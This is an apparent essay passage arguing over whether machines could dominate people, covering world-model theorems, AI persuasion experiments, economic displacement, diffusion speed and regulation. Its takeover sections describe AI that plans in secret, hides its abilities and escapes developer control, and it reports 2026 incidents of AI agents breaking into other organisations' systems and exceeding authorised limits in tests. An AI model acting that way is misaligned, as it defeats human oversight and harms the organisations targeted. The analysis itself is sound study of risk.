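Suppose an agent sends Marta reminders, and she answers 70 per cent of them. We let the agent choose between two goals, one that she answers at most 50 of the next 100 reminders and the other that she answers more than 50. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will choose the second goal, because it is more likely to succeed. If we then raise the dividing line one reminder at a time, the agent will switch to the first goal at around 70, and we can infer from this how often Marta answers. The agent needs this information to choose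 well, even if nobody programmed it to store the figure.

The result also says how accurate the information must be. If something happens with probability P, the figure we recover from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as that agent. With this δ and P = 0.7, the error is at most 7 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 2 points if it can handle 1,001.

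This supports step 2 much better than the 1970 theorem does. A machine that could reliably achieve long and complicated goals among people would have to contain a good deal of information about how they respond. Richens and colleagues also conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to achieve long-term goals where nobody can learn how things work, which a defender of the premise would welcome.

But the theorem does not require a complete model. Suppose that one reminder in a thousand makes Marta so angry that she throws away her phone. With goals of 101 steps, the agent's estimate of that probability may be wrong by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true value. So a very capable agent could contain no sign that this ever happens. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned a model at all.

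The standard of competence is also relative to the best possible agent. If half of what Marta does is due to chance, that agent will often fail too, and a machine can meet the standard by failing only slightly more often. So the theorem implies that capable agents would have to know the odds of what people will do, but not that people who are hard to predict are safe from them.

It also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant and that the probabilities never change, neither of which is true of life among people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random, though the model we can recover from agents that randomise is less accurate. The probabilities still have to stay fixed. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier shown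 that an agent that can adapt to enough different changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. To keep control of Marta after the flood, a machine would therefore need to know why she takes the bus, as well as how often.

### How much detail a goal requires

In Conant and Ashby's example, a hunter needs to know where a pheasant will be in half a second, but not where it will sleep. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, whose models may cover some parts of the world in more detail than others, depending on what helps the systems predict and decide. A machine that deals with people needs far more detail about some things than others.

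| What the machine settles | What it has to know |
|---|---|
| Whether Marta stays in a building | That she can't get through a locked door |
| How much an insurer earns | How often customers of each kind make claims |
| Who wins an election | How enough of the voters would respond to a campaign |
| Whether Marta takes a job abroad | What she wants, and what would change her mind |
| Every word she says tomorrow | Nearly everything about her and the people she meets |

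Machine dominance, as we have defined it, means that machines settle what happens in matters people care about. People care a great deal about the first four matters in the table and hardly at all about the fifth. Settling the first requires no model of Marta in particular, the second and third require at most a type-level model, the fourth requires a rough token-level one, and only the fifth comes close to requiring a complete model.

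A machine can also make up for a poor model by correcting its mistakes. Conant and Ashby use the example of a cow keeping its blood warm. Its brain can wait until the blood cools and then produce more heat, or it can respond to cold air on the skin before the blood cools. They consider the first method inferior because the brain acts only after something has gone wrong. But this method requires very little foresight. A machine that controlled Marta's bank account would not have to predict that she was going to buy a forbidden book, because it could freeze the account once it detected the payment.

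A machine can't correct its mistakes once people have switched it off, so a single mistake can end its dominance. Step 3 of the defence therefore identifies a real danger for a machine with an incomplete model of people. But step 4 doesn't follow from it, because the danger makes dominance insecure, not impossible. Governments have ruled millions of people without knowing what any one of them would do next. The East German government dominated its citizens for forty years, though hardly anyone foresaw that it would lose power in the autumn of 1989.

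The defender could reply that dominance should mean control that nobody can ever escape. The premise may well be true under that definition, but the three-step argument would then show only that machines cannot dominate people with certainty forever. It would not rule out machines controlling people for forty years, which would be long enough to worry about.

### Winning with a small model, or with none of the opponent

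Simple machines could already guess people's choices better than chance in the 1950s. David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built one that played a game in which it tried to guess which of two options, such as heads or tails, a person would choose. Against someone who chose at random, it would be right about half the time, but people are bad at choosing at random. They may avoid long runs of the same choice or tend to switch after losing.

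Hagelbarger's colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine. It distinguished eight situations by whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched in between. Its entire model of a person was two yes-or-no facts about each situation, 16 in all. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that they would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

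Hagelbarger's machine reportedly guessed right about 53.3 per cent of the time, a small advantage that would still usually put it ahead in a long game. In 1,000 rounds, we would expect a machine this good to win 533. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation around that number, is √(1,000 × 0.533 × 0.467), or about 16 rounds. The machine would draw or lose only if it won at least 33 rounds fewer than expected, which is about two standard deviations. It therefore has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 71 per cent after 100.

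A machine that makes thousands of similar decisions about people, such as which advertisement to show them or what price to ask, can do very well with a model that is wrong nearly half the time, just as a casino can make money while losing nearly half its bets.

Some programs win without a model of the particular people they play. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus learned by playing copies of itself, and it calculated some way ahead during games. It did not study its opponents' habits or adapt to them. Over 10,000 hands, each against five professionals, it won about $5 a hand, with each chip counted as a dollar and the larger compulsory bet set at $100.

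The earlier program Libratus played two-player poker, where in theory there is a strategy that cannot lose on average, however unpredictable the opponent is. Pluribus won at six-player poker even though no such guarantee exists there.

Landgrebe and Smith think that successes of this kind show little about the wider world, since they come from narrow settings completely determined by rules. They have a point, because poker players can't change the rules, and teaming up against the program would be cheating. The number of chips also settles who has won, while people disagree about what would count as winning in politics. And the coin-guessing machine could lose 467 rounds in 1,000 and still come out ahead, but outside such games a single loss may end the contest.

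The rules also restrict the machine. Pluribus could only make moves that poker allows. Machine wins in games therefore show that being hard to model is not enough to protect someone, but they don't show that a machine could dominate people outside games.

### Whether machines would have to persuade us

Landgrebe and Smith have a separate argument that machines will not take over, and it does not say that a machine must model the people it rules. It concerns the *Singularity*, a point after which the development of AI becomes irreversible and nobody can control it:

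- D1. A Singularity would require an AI that can build a machine more intelligent than itself.
- D2. At least in the early stages, the AI would need people's help to do this, and would therefore have to persuade them to work towards a series of very complex goals.
- D3. Only an artificial general intelligence could achieve such goals.
- D4. So a Singularity would require an artificial general intelligence.
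- E. Since an artificial general intelligence is impossible, so is the Singularity.

The conclusion depends on their case against general AI, which has serious gaps. D2 is doubtful too, because an AI might well need people's help without having to persuade them. Thousands of engineers already work on more capable machines because companies pay them to, and many find the work exciting. Even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out only one route to dominance. People could still hand over one decision after another to machines that never improved themselves.

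In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith grant that a program can usefully approximate part of what a complex system produces, as translation programs do with language, although nobody can model the system itself. They also warn of systems that manipulate what people see, want and do, such as Facebook and YouTube. If they are right about this, machines can already influence people without a complete model of them, though in these cases a company decides what the influence is for.

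### How persuasive machines are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current language models persuade people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them to support the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

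The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group of experts could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
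|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After this coaching, the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

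The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its speed and length let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restrictions. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims shifted opinions further. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally effective.

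The AI and the person were strangers, and the researchers gave the AI the same basic strategy of supplying a lot of information to everybody, so it apparently did not win by understanding each person better. The models that fail to predict how a particular person differs from the average can still change that person's mind more often than a champion debater can.

When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people outside a study will spend 15 minutes arguing about politics with a stranger.

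In the fourth study, the AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### What these results do to a prediction of 2025

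We can compare these results with a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argued that so much in these areas depends on chance that people are already close to the best possible performance.

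The AI outperformed trained debaters, canvassers and fundraisers. But the first three studies measured opinions, not actions, and agreeing with a policy proposal is usually not against anyone's interest. The fourth measured an action that cost people money, but they could lose at most a pound, and people who give to a children's charity generally approve of what they are doing. Persuading somebody to hand their savings to a swindler would be a much better test. The human persuaders also worked alone, without software to help them write.

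The prediction about persuasion therefore still stands as worded, but the reason for it looks weaker. If trained people had been close to the limit of what conversation can achieve, a machine couldn't have beaten them by this much just by supplying more claims. People may resist more when their own interests are at stake, but that is a different reason, and these experiments did not test it.

The best human forecasters were still ahead of language models in 2025. Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters,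 who are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. Extrapolating from earlier improvements, it expected the models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

In the same year, a system made by the company Mantic came eighth in a forecasting contest with more than 500 entrants, most of them not trained forecasters. A few people still beat it. The institute's test includes many questions on subjects like share prices and the weather, so even a tie on that test would not settle the prediction about geopolitics. Models have improved a good deal since these results, so we can't tell from them who is ahead now.

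If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about chance, no machine will ever forecast elections much better than people do. Chance would limit what a machine could plan for, but it would limit its human opponents just as much. A small advantage may still be enough, as it was for the coin-guessing machine.

### A complete model without the power to act

Suppose somebody builds a complete model of Marta and runs it on a computer with no connection to anything else. The model predicts exactly how she would respond to every offer and threat, but her life doesn't change if nobody reads the results. Meteorologists with a perfect model of a hurricane would still have to tell people to board up their windows. Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that predict but never act, because they think these would be safer than agents.

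The model becomes much more useful if we let the computer send Marta messages. The computer could try a million messages on the model, far more than any debater could rehearse, and send her the one that worked best. But this helps only if some message would work. The computer might find that nothing anyone could write would persuade Marta to sign over her house, or that she deletes messages from strangers unread. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI still has to reach people, who have limited attention and use platforms that may check who is writing.

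The model's value therefore depends on what its user can do. An insurer that could predict Marta perfectly would have a lot of power over her, because it already sets her premiums and decides whether to pay her claims. If it handed these decisions to a program and nobody could take them back, the program would have much of that power even if it predicted her no better than the insurer does now.

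## How far adaptability protects people in scenarios of machine dominance

If a program run by an insurer treats its customers badly, they can do something about it. They can change insurers, go to court, or vote for a government that requires a person to decide on claims. Many people expect that we would respond to any attempt at machine dominance in some such way. Their argument might run as follows:

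1. Whatever machines do, some response would keep people in control or give them control back.
2. People will find that response in time.
3. They will still have the means and the will to use it.
4. So machines will not dominate people, at least not for long.

Step 1 has to be about control, because people can also adapt to being dominated. A prisoner may learn the rules, get on well with the guards and make his cell comfortable without getting any closer to release. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the larger example of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their cultures are in some ways livelier than ever, since modern tools help artists make and share their work, but they have little influence in the states they live in. Evidence that people cope well with change therefore supports the argument only if they cope in ways that keep them in control.

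### A sudden seizure of power

The mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, described the idea behind most stories of a sudden takeover in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He favoured building it, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so soon.

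Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a machine might take over. Its programmers make most of the improvements until it becomes better than they are at designing AI. It then improves itself rapidly and plans in secret, while behaving well enough that nobody switches it off. It acts openly only once it is strong enough to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control and gathers resources before anyone notices. They don't claim to know how a real takeover would go, but compare it to chess, where we can be sure a strong program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves.

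Early in a scenario of machine dominance, people can easily respond by switching the machine off or not building it, but it is hard to find out in time that they need to. People usually adapt by noticing a problem and correcting it, and the machine in Bostrom's scenario hides any sign of trouble until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine could beat the Go program KataGo because another program had been able to attack it repeatedly while it stayed the same. Nobody would get that much practice against a machine that was hiding its abilities. Once it had won, people might neither know how to respond nor be able to.

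Adaptability therefore offers little protection once this scenario is well under way. But the scenario may never start, because it depends on how fast machines can improve themselves. If the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor and each later generation needs half as long as the one before, the times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) never add up to more than 24 months, so any number of generations could fit into two years. If each generation instead takes 20 per cent longer than the last because the easy improvements have gone, ten generations take about 26 years. Institutions could hardly do anything in the first case before it was over, but would have decades to respond in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, since no machine has yet designed its successor without people.

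### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to dominance that requires no secret plan. They think societies serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Less obviously, economies and governments have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that neglects its schools will have fewer skilled people to tax, and a dictator who orders soldiers to shoot at a crowd has to worry that they may refuse.

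If machines did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and protected the rulers, those rulers would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend little on taxes from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

In this scenario, people would have good responses available for many years, such as taxing the owners of the machines or requiring human judges and police officers. They would have plenty of time to notice the change, but they might not recognise it as a danger. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy could grow, crime fall and public services improve while people were losing their influence.

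A slow change gives people more time to find a response, but they would also gradually lose the means to carry it out. If dockers do 90 per cent of a port's work, a strike closes the port, but if they do only 10 per cent, the port may hardly slow down. A government with automated surveillance may also be able to break up a protest before it becomes large enough to matter.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario treats people as onlookers and includes only feedback effects that make matters worse, when people often organise against technologies that harm them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike for limits on the use of AI, and some opponents have tried to sabotage new models by planting bad training data.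 The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, which may make it easier for them to organise.

Jedlička expects a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful machines could cause an upheaval before anybody builds them, and he calls this a "social singularity". He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better because it has stronger social protection.

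Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility. The scenario is a reflexive prediction, since people who believe it may organise to prevent it. But resistance often fails. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the looms stayed. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a single country may find it hard to limit its machines' power, because it could fall behind rivals that give theirs more. Jedlička's argument shows that many people would want to respond, but their success would depend on how much power they still had when they tried.

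### Whether people would go the way of horses

The third scenario is economic displacement, which people often compare to what happened to horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Engines had taken over much of their work. A horse could always have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered its feed.

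The usual reply is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economics writer Noah Smith applied to AI in 2024. According to this principle, even if machines are better than people at everything, it makes economic sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other work to people, as long as there aren't enough machines to do everything.

Suppose that in an hour, a computer at the insurer where Marta works can settle 100 claims or write 10 letters, while Marta can settle 2 claims or write 1 letter. The company still has a use for Marta, even though the computer is far better at both tasks. If she spends an hour writing a letter that the computer would otherwise have written, the computer can settle 10 more claims, whereas she could have settled only 2 in that hour.

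The principle doesn't determine how much the company will pay her. Her hour of work on a letter saves six minutes of computer time, so it is worth no more to the company than those six minutes. If the computer costs $300 an hour, she can earn up to $30 an hour. If the price drops to $20, she still has a job, as the horse could have had, but it pays at most $2 an hour, which is too little to live on.

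Smith expects computing power to stay expensive because it will have so many uses, and in that case wages could be high. But demand for computing power could also raise other prices. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines also need land, energy and raw materials, and that people might be unable to afford necessities if machines made more profitable use of these resources.

Recent economic models give similar results. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages end up at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, as in Marta's case. Workers' share of national income, which has been around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, shrinks towards zero. A small share of a huge economy could still be a good income, but workers would have very little economic power.

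In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks that machines cannot yet do, but collapse if machines eventually do everything. Kulveit and colleagues adapt one of these simulations, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. Rising wages therefore do not prove that workers are safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall might respond too late.

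So far there is little sign of a collapse in employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers in August 2026, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

Unlike horses, people can vote, so they could tax the owners of machines and share out the money, or give everybody shares in the companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that if AI displaces workers on a large scale, much of the protection has to come from managing how society uses AI and meeting people's needs. This response could work as long as governments have to listen to voters, which would no longer be the case if people had lost their political influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

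### Whether a cleverer machine is a stronger one

All three scenarios assume that machines with superior abilities would also be more powerful. The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, doubts that intelligence alone brings this kind of power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People dominate other animals mainly because of *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits and improves, and only partly because of individual intelligence.
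2. So a machine that is more intelligent than any person will not necessarily be more powerful than people are together.
3. Machines could acquire a culture too, but a culture solves problems better if its members think in different ways.
4. So machines would have a reason to keep people around and let them flourish.

In 1846, two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Arctic, and their crews all died. About fifty years later, the explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island and survived, because the Netsilik Inuit who lived there taught him how. The crews, like Burke and Wills in Australia, lacked local knowledge. Nobody can work out alone, in one winter, how to sew the right clothes, build a warm house of snow and hunt in the dark.

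Levy also cites an experiment in which chimpanzees and children watched somebody use a rake to pull sweets towards them. The demonstrator held the rake with the teeth down, so many sweets slipped through. The chimpanzees turned it over and got more sweets, while the children copied the demonstrator. Copying was less clever here, but Levy thinks people copy so readily because over many generations it has served them better than working everything out for themselves.

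This is a good argument against assuming that a very intelligent machine with no other resources would quickly outdo mankind. But language models begin with much of what our culture has put into words, and what one model learns can be passed to thousands of copies, while people have to teach every child from the beginning. Levy foresaw that machines might learn from our digitised books, but thought they would still need a living culture to keep up with a changing world. Machines that share new results with one another would have at least part of such a culture.

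Some human knowledge, such as how a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse, is not written down. That may slow machines down, although they can collect their own data once they operate in hospitals.

The claim about diversity has some support from Peng and colleagues' digital twins, whose answers varied less than people's. A machine that needed many different opinions might therefore do better to ask real people than to simulate them. Levy admits that machines might learn to simulate diversity better. Even if they didn't, they would have a reason to consult people, but not to obey them, and they might need the opinions of only a few thousand.

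### How much time slow diffusion gives

Unlike Levy, who considers what machines could do, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how long it would take. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, getting people and firms to use them, and making the wider changes needed to benefit from them. Each stage takes time. The benefits of electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from putting electric motors into their old buildings until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and trained workers differently.

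Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In practice it missed two thirds of cases. After experiences like this, hospitals are unlikely to let a new program make decisions just because it tests well.

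They also argue that we should worry about machines' power instead of their intelligence. Machines may become ever more capable, but people can decide how much power to give them. People can limit what a program can access, inspect its records, and install automatic stops like those that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast.

The adoption figures for 2026 partly support them. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenues above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Mert Demirer and colleagues found the same gap among programmers, with AI increasing coding activity by up to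 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

Capabilities have grown much faster than this, as the jump in the best ARC-AGI-3 score within six months shows. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, as they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They also warn that the number of people who can use a feature may be a poor measure of its importance. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

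A greater difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that AI companies have been fast to adopt AI themselves. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. An AI company can start using its own new model on the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or tax offices to adopt it. The risk of a sudden seizure of power depends on how fast AI spreads within such companies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because machines would still depend on experiments and institutions in the outside world. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if machines learn to improve themselves.

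In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not their view of danger. They grant that slow diffusion doesn't hold back a criminal, who can use a new program the same afternoon without waiting for organisations to change. Their answer is *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, for example by helping hospitals find weaknesses in their computers before attackers do. This is a sensible form of adaptation, but it has to happen before the attack, and they call governments' efforts so far "underwhelming".

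### Sixty-four times too late

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months.

Suppose an institution needs two years to respond to a capability that doubles at this rate. The capability doubles six times in those two years, so it has grown 2⁶ = 64 times by the time the response takes effect. For example, a regulator may notice that programs can do unsupervised tasks that take a person an hour, and start drafting a rule that somebody must check each piece of work before a company uses it. When the rule comes into force, a single piece of work can be a task that would take a person 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work.

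| Time the capability needs to double | Time the institution needs to respond | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 years | 64 times |
| 4 months | 1 year | 8 times |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 7 months | 2 years | about 11 times |
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 times |

The example assumes that the trend continues, which it may not. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its current set contains too few long tasks. A task 64 times as long is also not 64 times as dangerous. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most organisations won't be using the new capability by then, so the regulator has more time than the table indicates.

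The example also assumes that the institution prepares only for what it sees at the start. If early warning lets the regulator start work a year before the capability reaches a dangerous level, its response comes one year late instead of two, and the capability has grown to 8 times that level instead of 64. If it starts two years before, its response comes on time. But this requires a good forecast. A regulator that expected a doubling every seven months, as in METR's earlier figures, would prepare for only 11-fold growth over two years in which the capability grew 64-fold.

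It can also write rules that go out of date more slowly. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works just as well when cars become faster. Similarly, a rule that no program may move more than a certain sum without a person's consent would not need rewriting each time programs improved, though somebody would have to make sure programs could not get round it.

The European Union's AI Act shows both the delay and some adaptation. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. In July 2026, the Union postponed the duties for high-risk uses. According to *The National Law Review*, some will now start in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028. If capabilities kept doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold in the two years between the postponement and the final start date.

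Slowing development greatly reduces how much the capability grows, even if no institution becomes faster. With a doubling time of one year instead of four months, it grows 4-fold in two years instead of 64-fold.

### What the pauses of 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026, the companies that build the most capable models began to slow down. In July and the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

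In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent inspectors inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the inspectors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Later that month, after a further incident, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they operate tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in the company's tests.

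The companies responded within weeks and gave up some commercial advantage to do so, which is evidence that institutions can adapt quickly. But their task was easier than it would be in Bostrom's scenario, because the agents had left traces that people could find. A machine that waited until it was sure of success would not give people that warning.

The pauses gained little time. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 8 per cent in two weeks, so even a complete two-week stop would have postponed only that much growth. OpenAI had stopped only part of its work, and on 3 September it began to release Astra, the most capable model it had offered. The pauses could still be valuable if the companies used them to improve their safeguards, since a good safeguard keeps working after a pause ends.

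The pauses were also voluntary. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might give earlier warning of the next incident.

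In 2026 people noticed a danger, had an effective response and partly used it. Some companies were more willing to use it than others, and no outside institution had made the companies stop.

### Adapting by handing over control

People may also respond to capable machines by relying on them more, and can then lose the control they were trying to keep. For example, the software company that He and colleagues studied used automated reviewers because it had too few human ones, which left people with less influence over the code.

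Kulveit and colleagues show how this can happen to a whole society. Suppose machines take most jobs, and the government taxes the machines' owners and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, so people have adapted to the loss of work. But they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs taxes from their wages. If it stops listening to them, they no longer have the power that came from funding it. People could reduce this danger by owning shares in the machines directly, as long as the state continued to protect their property.

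Preparing for the future can have the same effect. If Marta's employer expects a program to settle every claim in five years, it has little reason to train young claims handlers today. When the program arrives, there may be nobody left who can settle claims without it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can happen even if the program turns out to be worse than expected.

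Competition between hybrids can reduce how much people check, even though hybrids are supposed to avoid such outcomes by keeping people involved. Suppose two insurers start out the same size. People check most decisions at the first, which grows by 10 per cent a year, and hardly any at the second, which grows by 20 per cent. The second insurer has about 70 per cent of their combined business after ten years and about 85 per cent after twenty. Neither company has changed how it works, and nobody has taken control away from anybody, but people now check a much smaller share of all decisions because customers have moved to the second insurer.

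Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pressure. They write that a person who has to approve every decision will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they expect companies that control their machines badly to suffer in the market. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise, which took more risks, lost its licence and had to give up its taxi business. In our example, the careless insurer would then grow more slowly than the careful one. This works when bad control leads to accidents that people can see and blame on the company, but less well when the machines' decisions are good for business but no longer the ones people would have made.

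They expect people to keep control by saying what they want and watching for trouble instead of approving each step. One critic wonders how much control this would leave. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which, on the critic's reading, Narayanan foresees chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. Executives are still in charge if they set the goal, understand the main alternatives and sometimes choose differently from the machine, but not if they sign whatever it recommends, however well the company is doing.

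We can tell whether the person or the program is running a company by looking at what happens when they disagree. If Marta can refuse a payment that the program has approved, and her employer can stay competitive while letting her do so, the hybrid preserves some human control. If her employer would lose customers to a rival each time she refused, it will sooner or later stop asking her. A law requiring every insurer to let a person overrule the program would remove that disadvantage. Legislators would then have to decide which decisions to protect, and they might also ask a program for advice.
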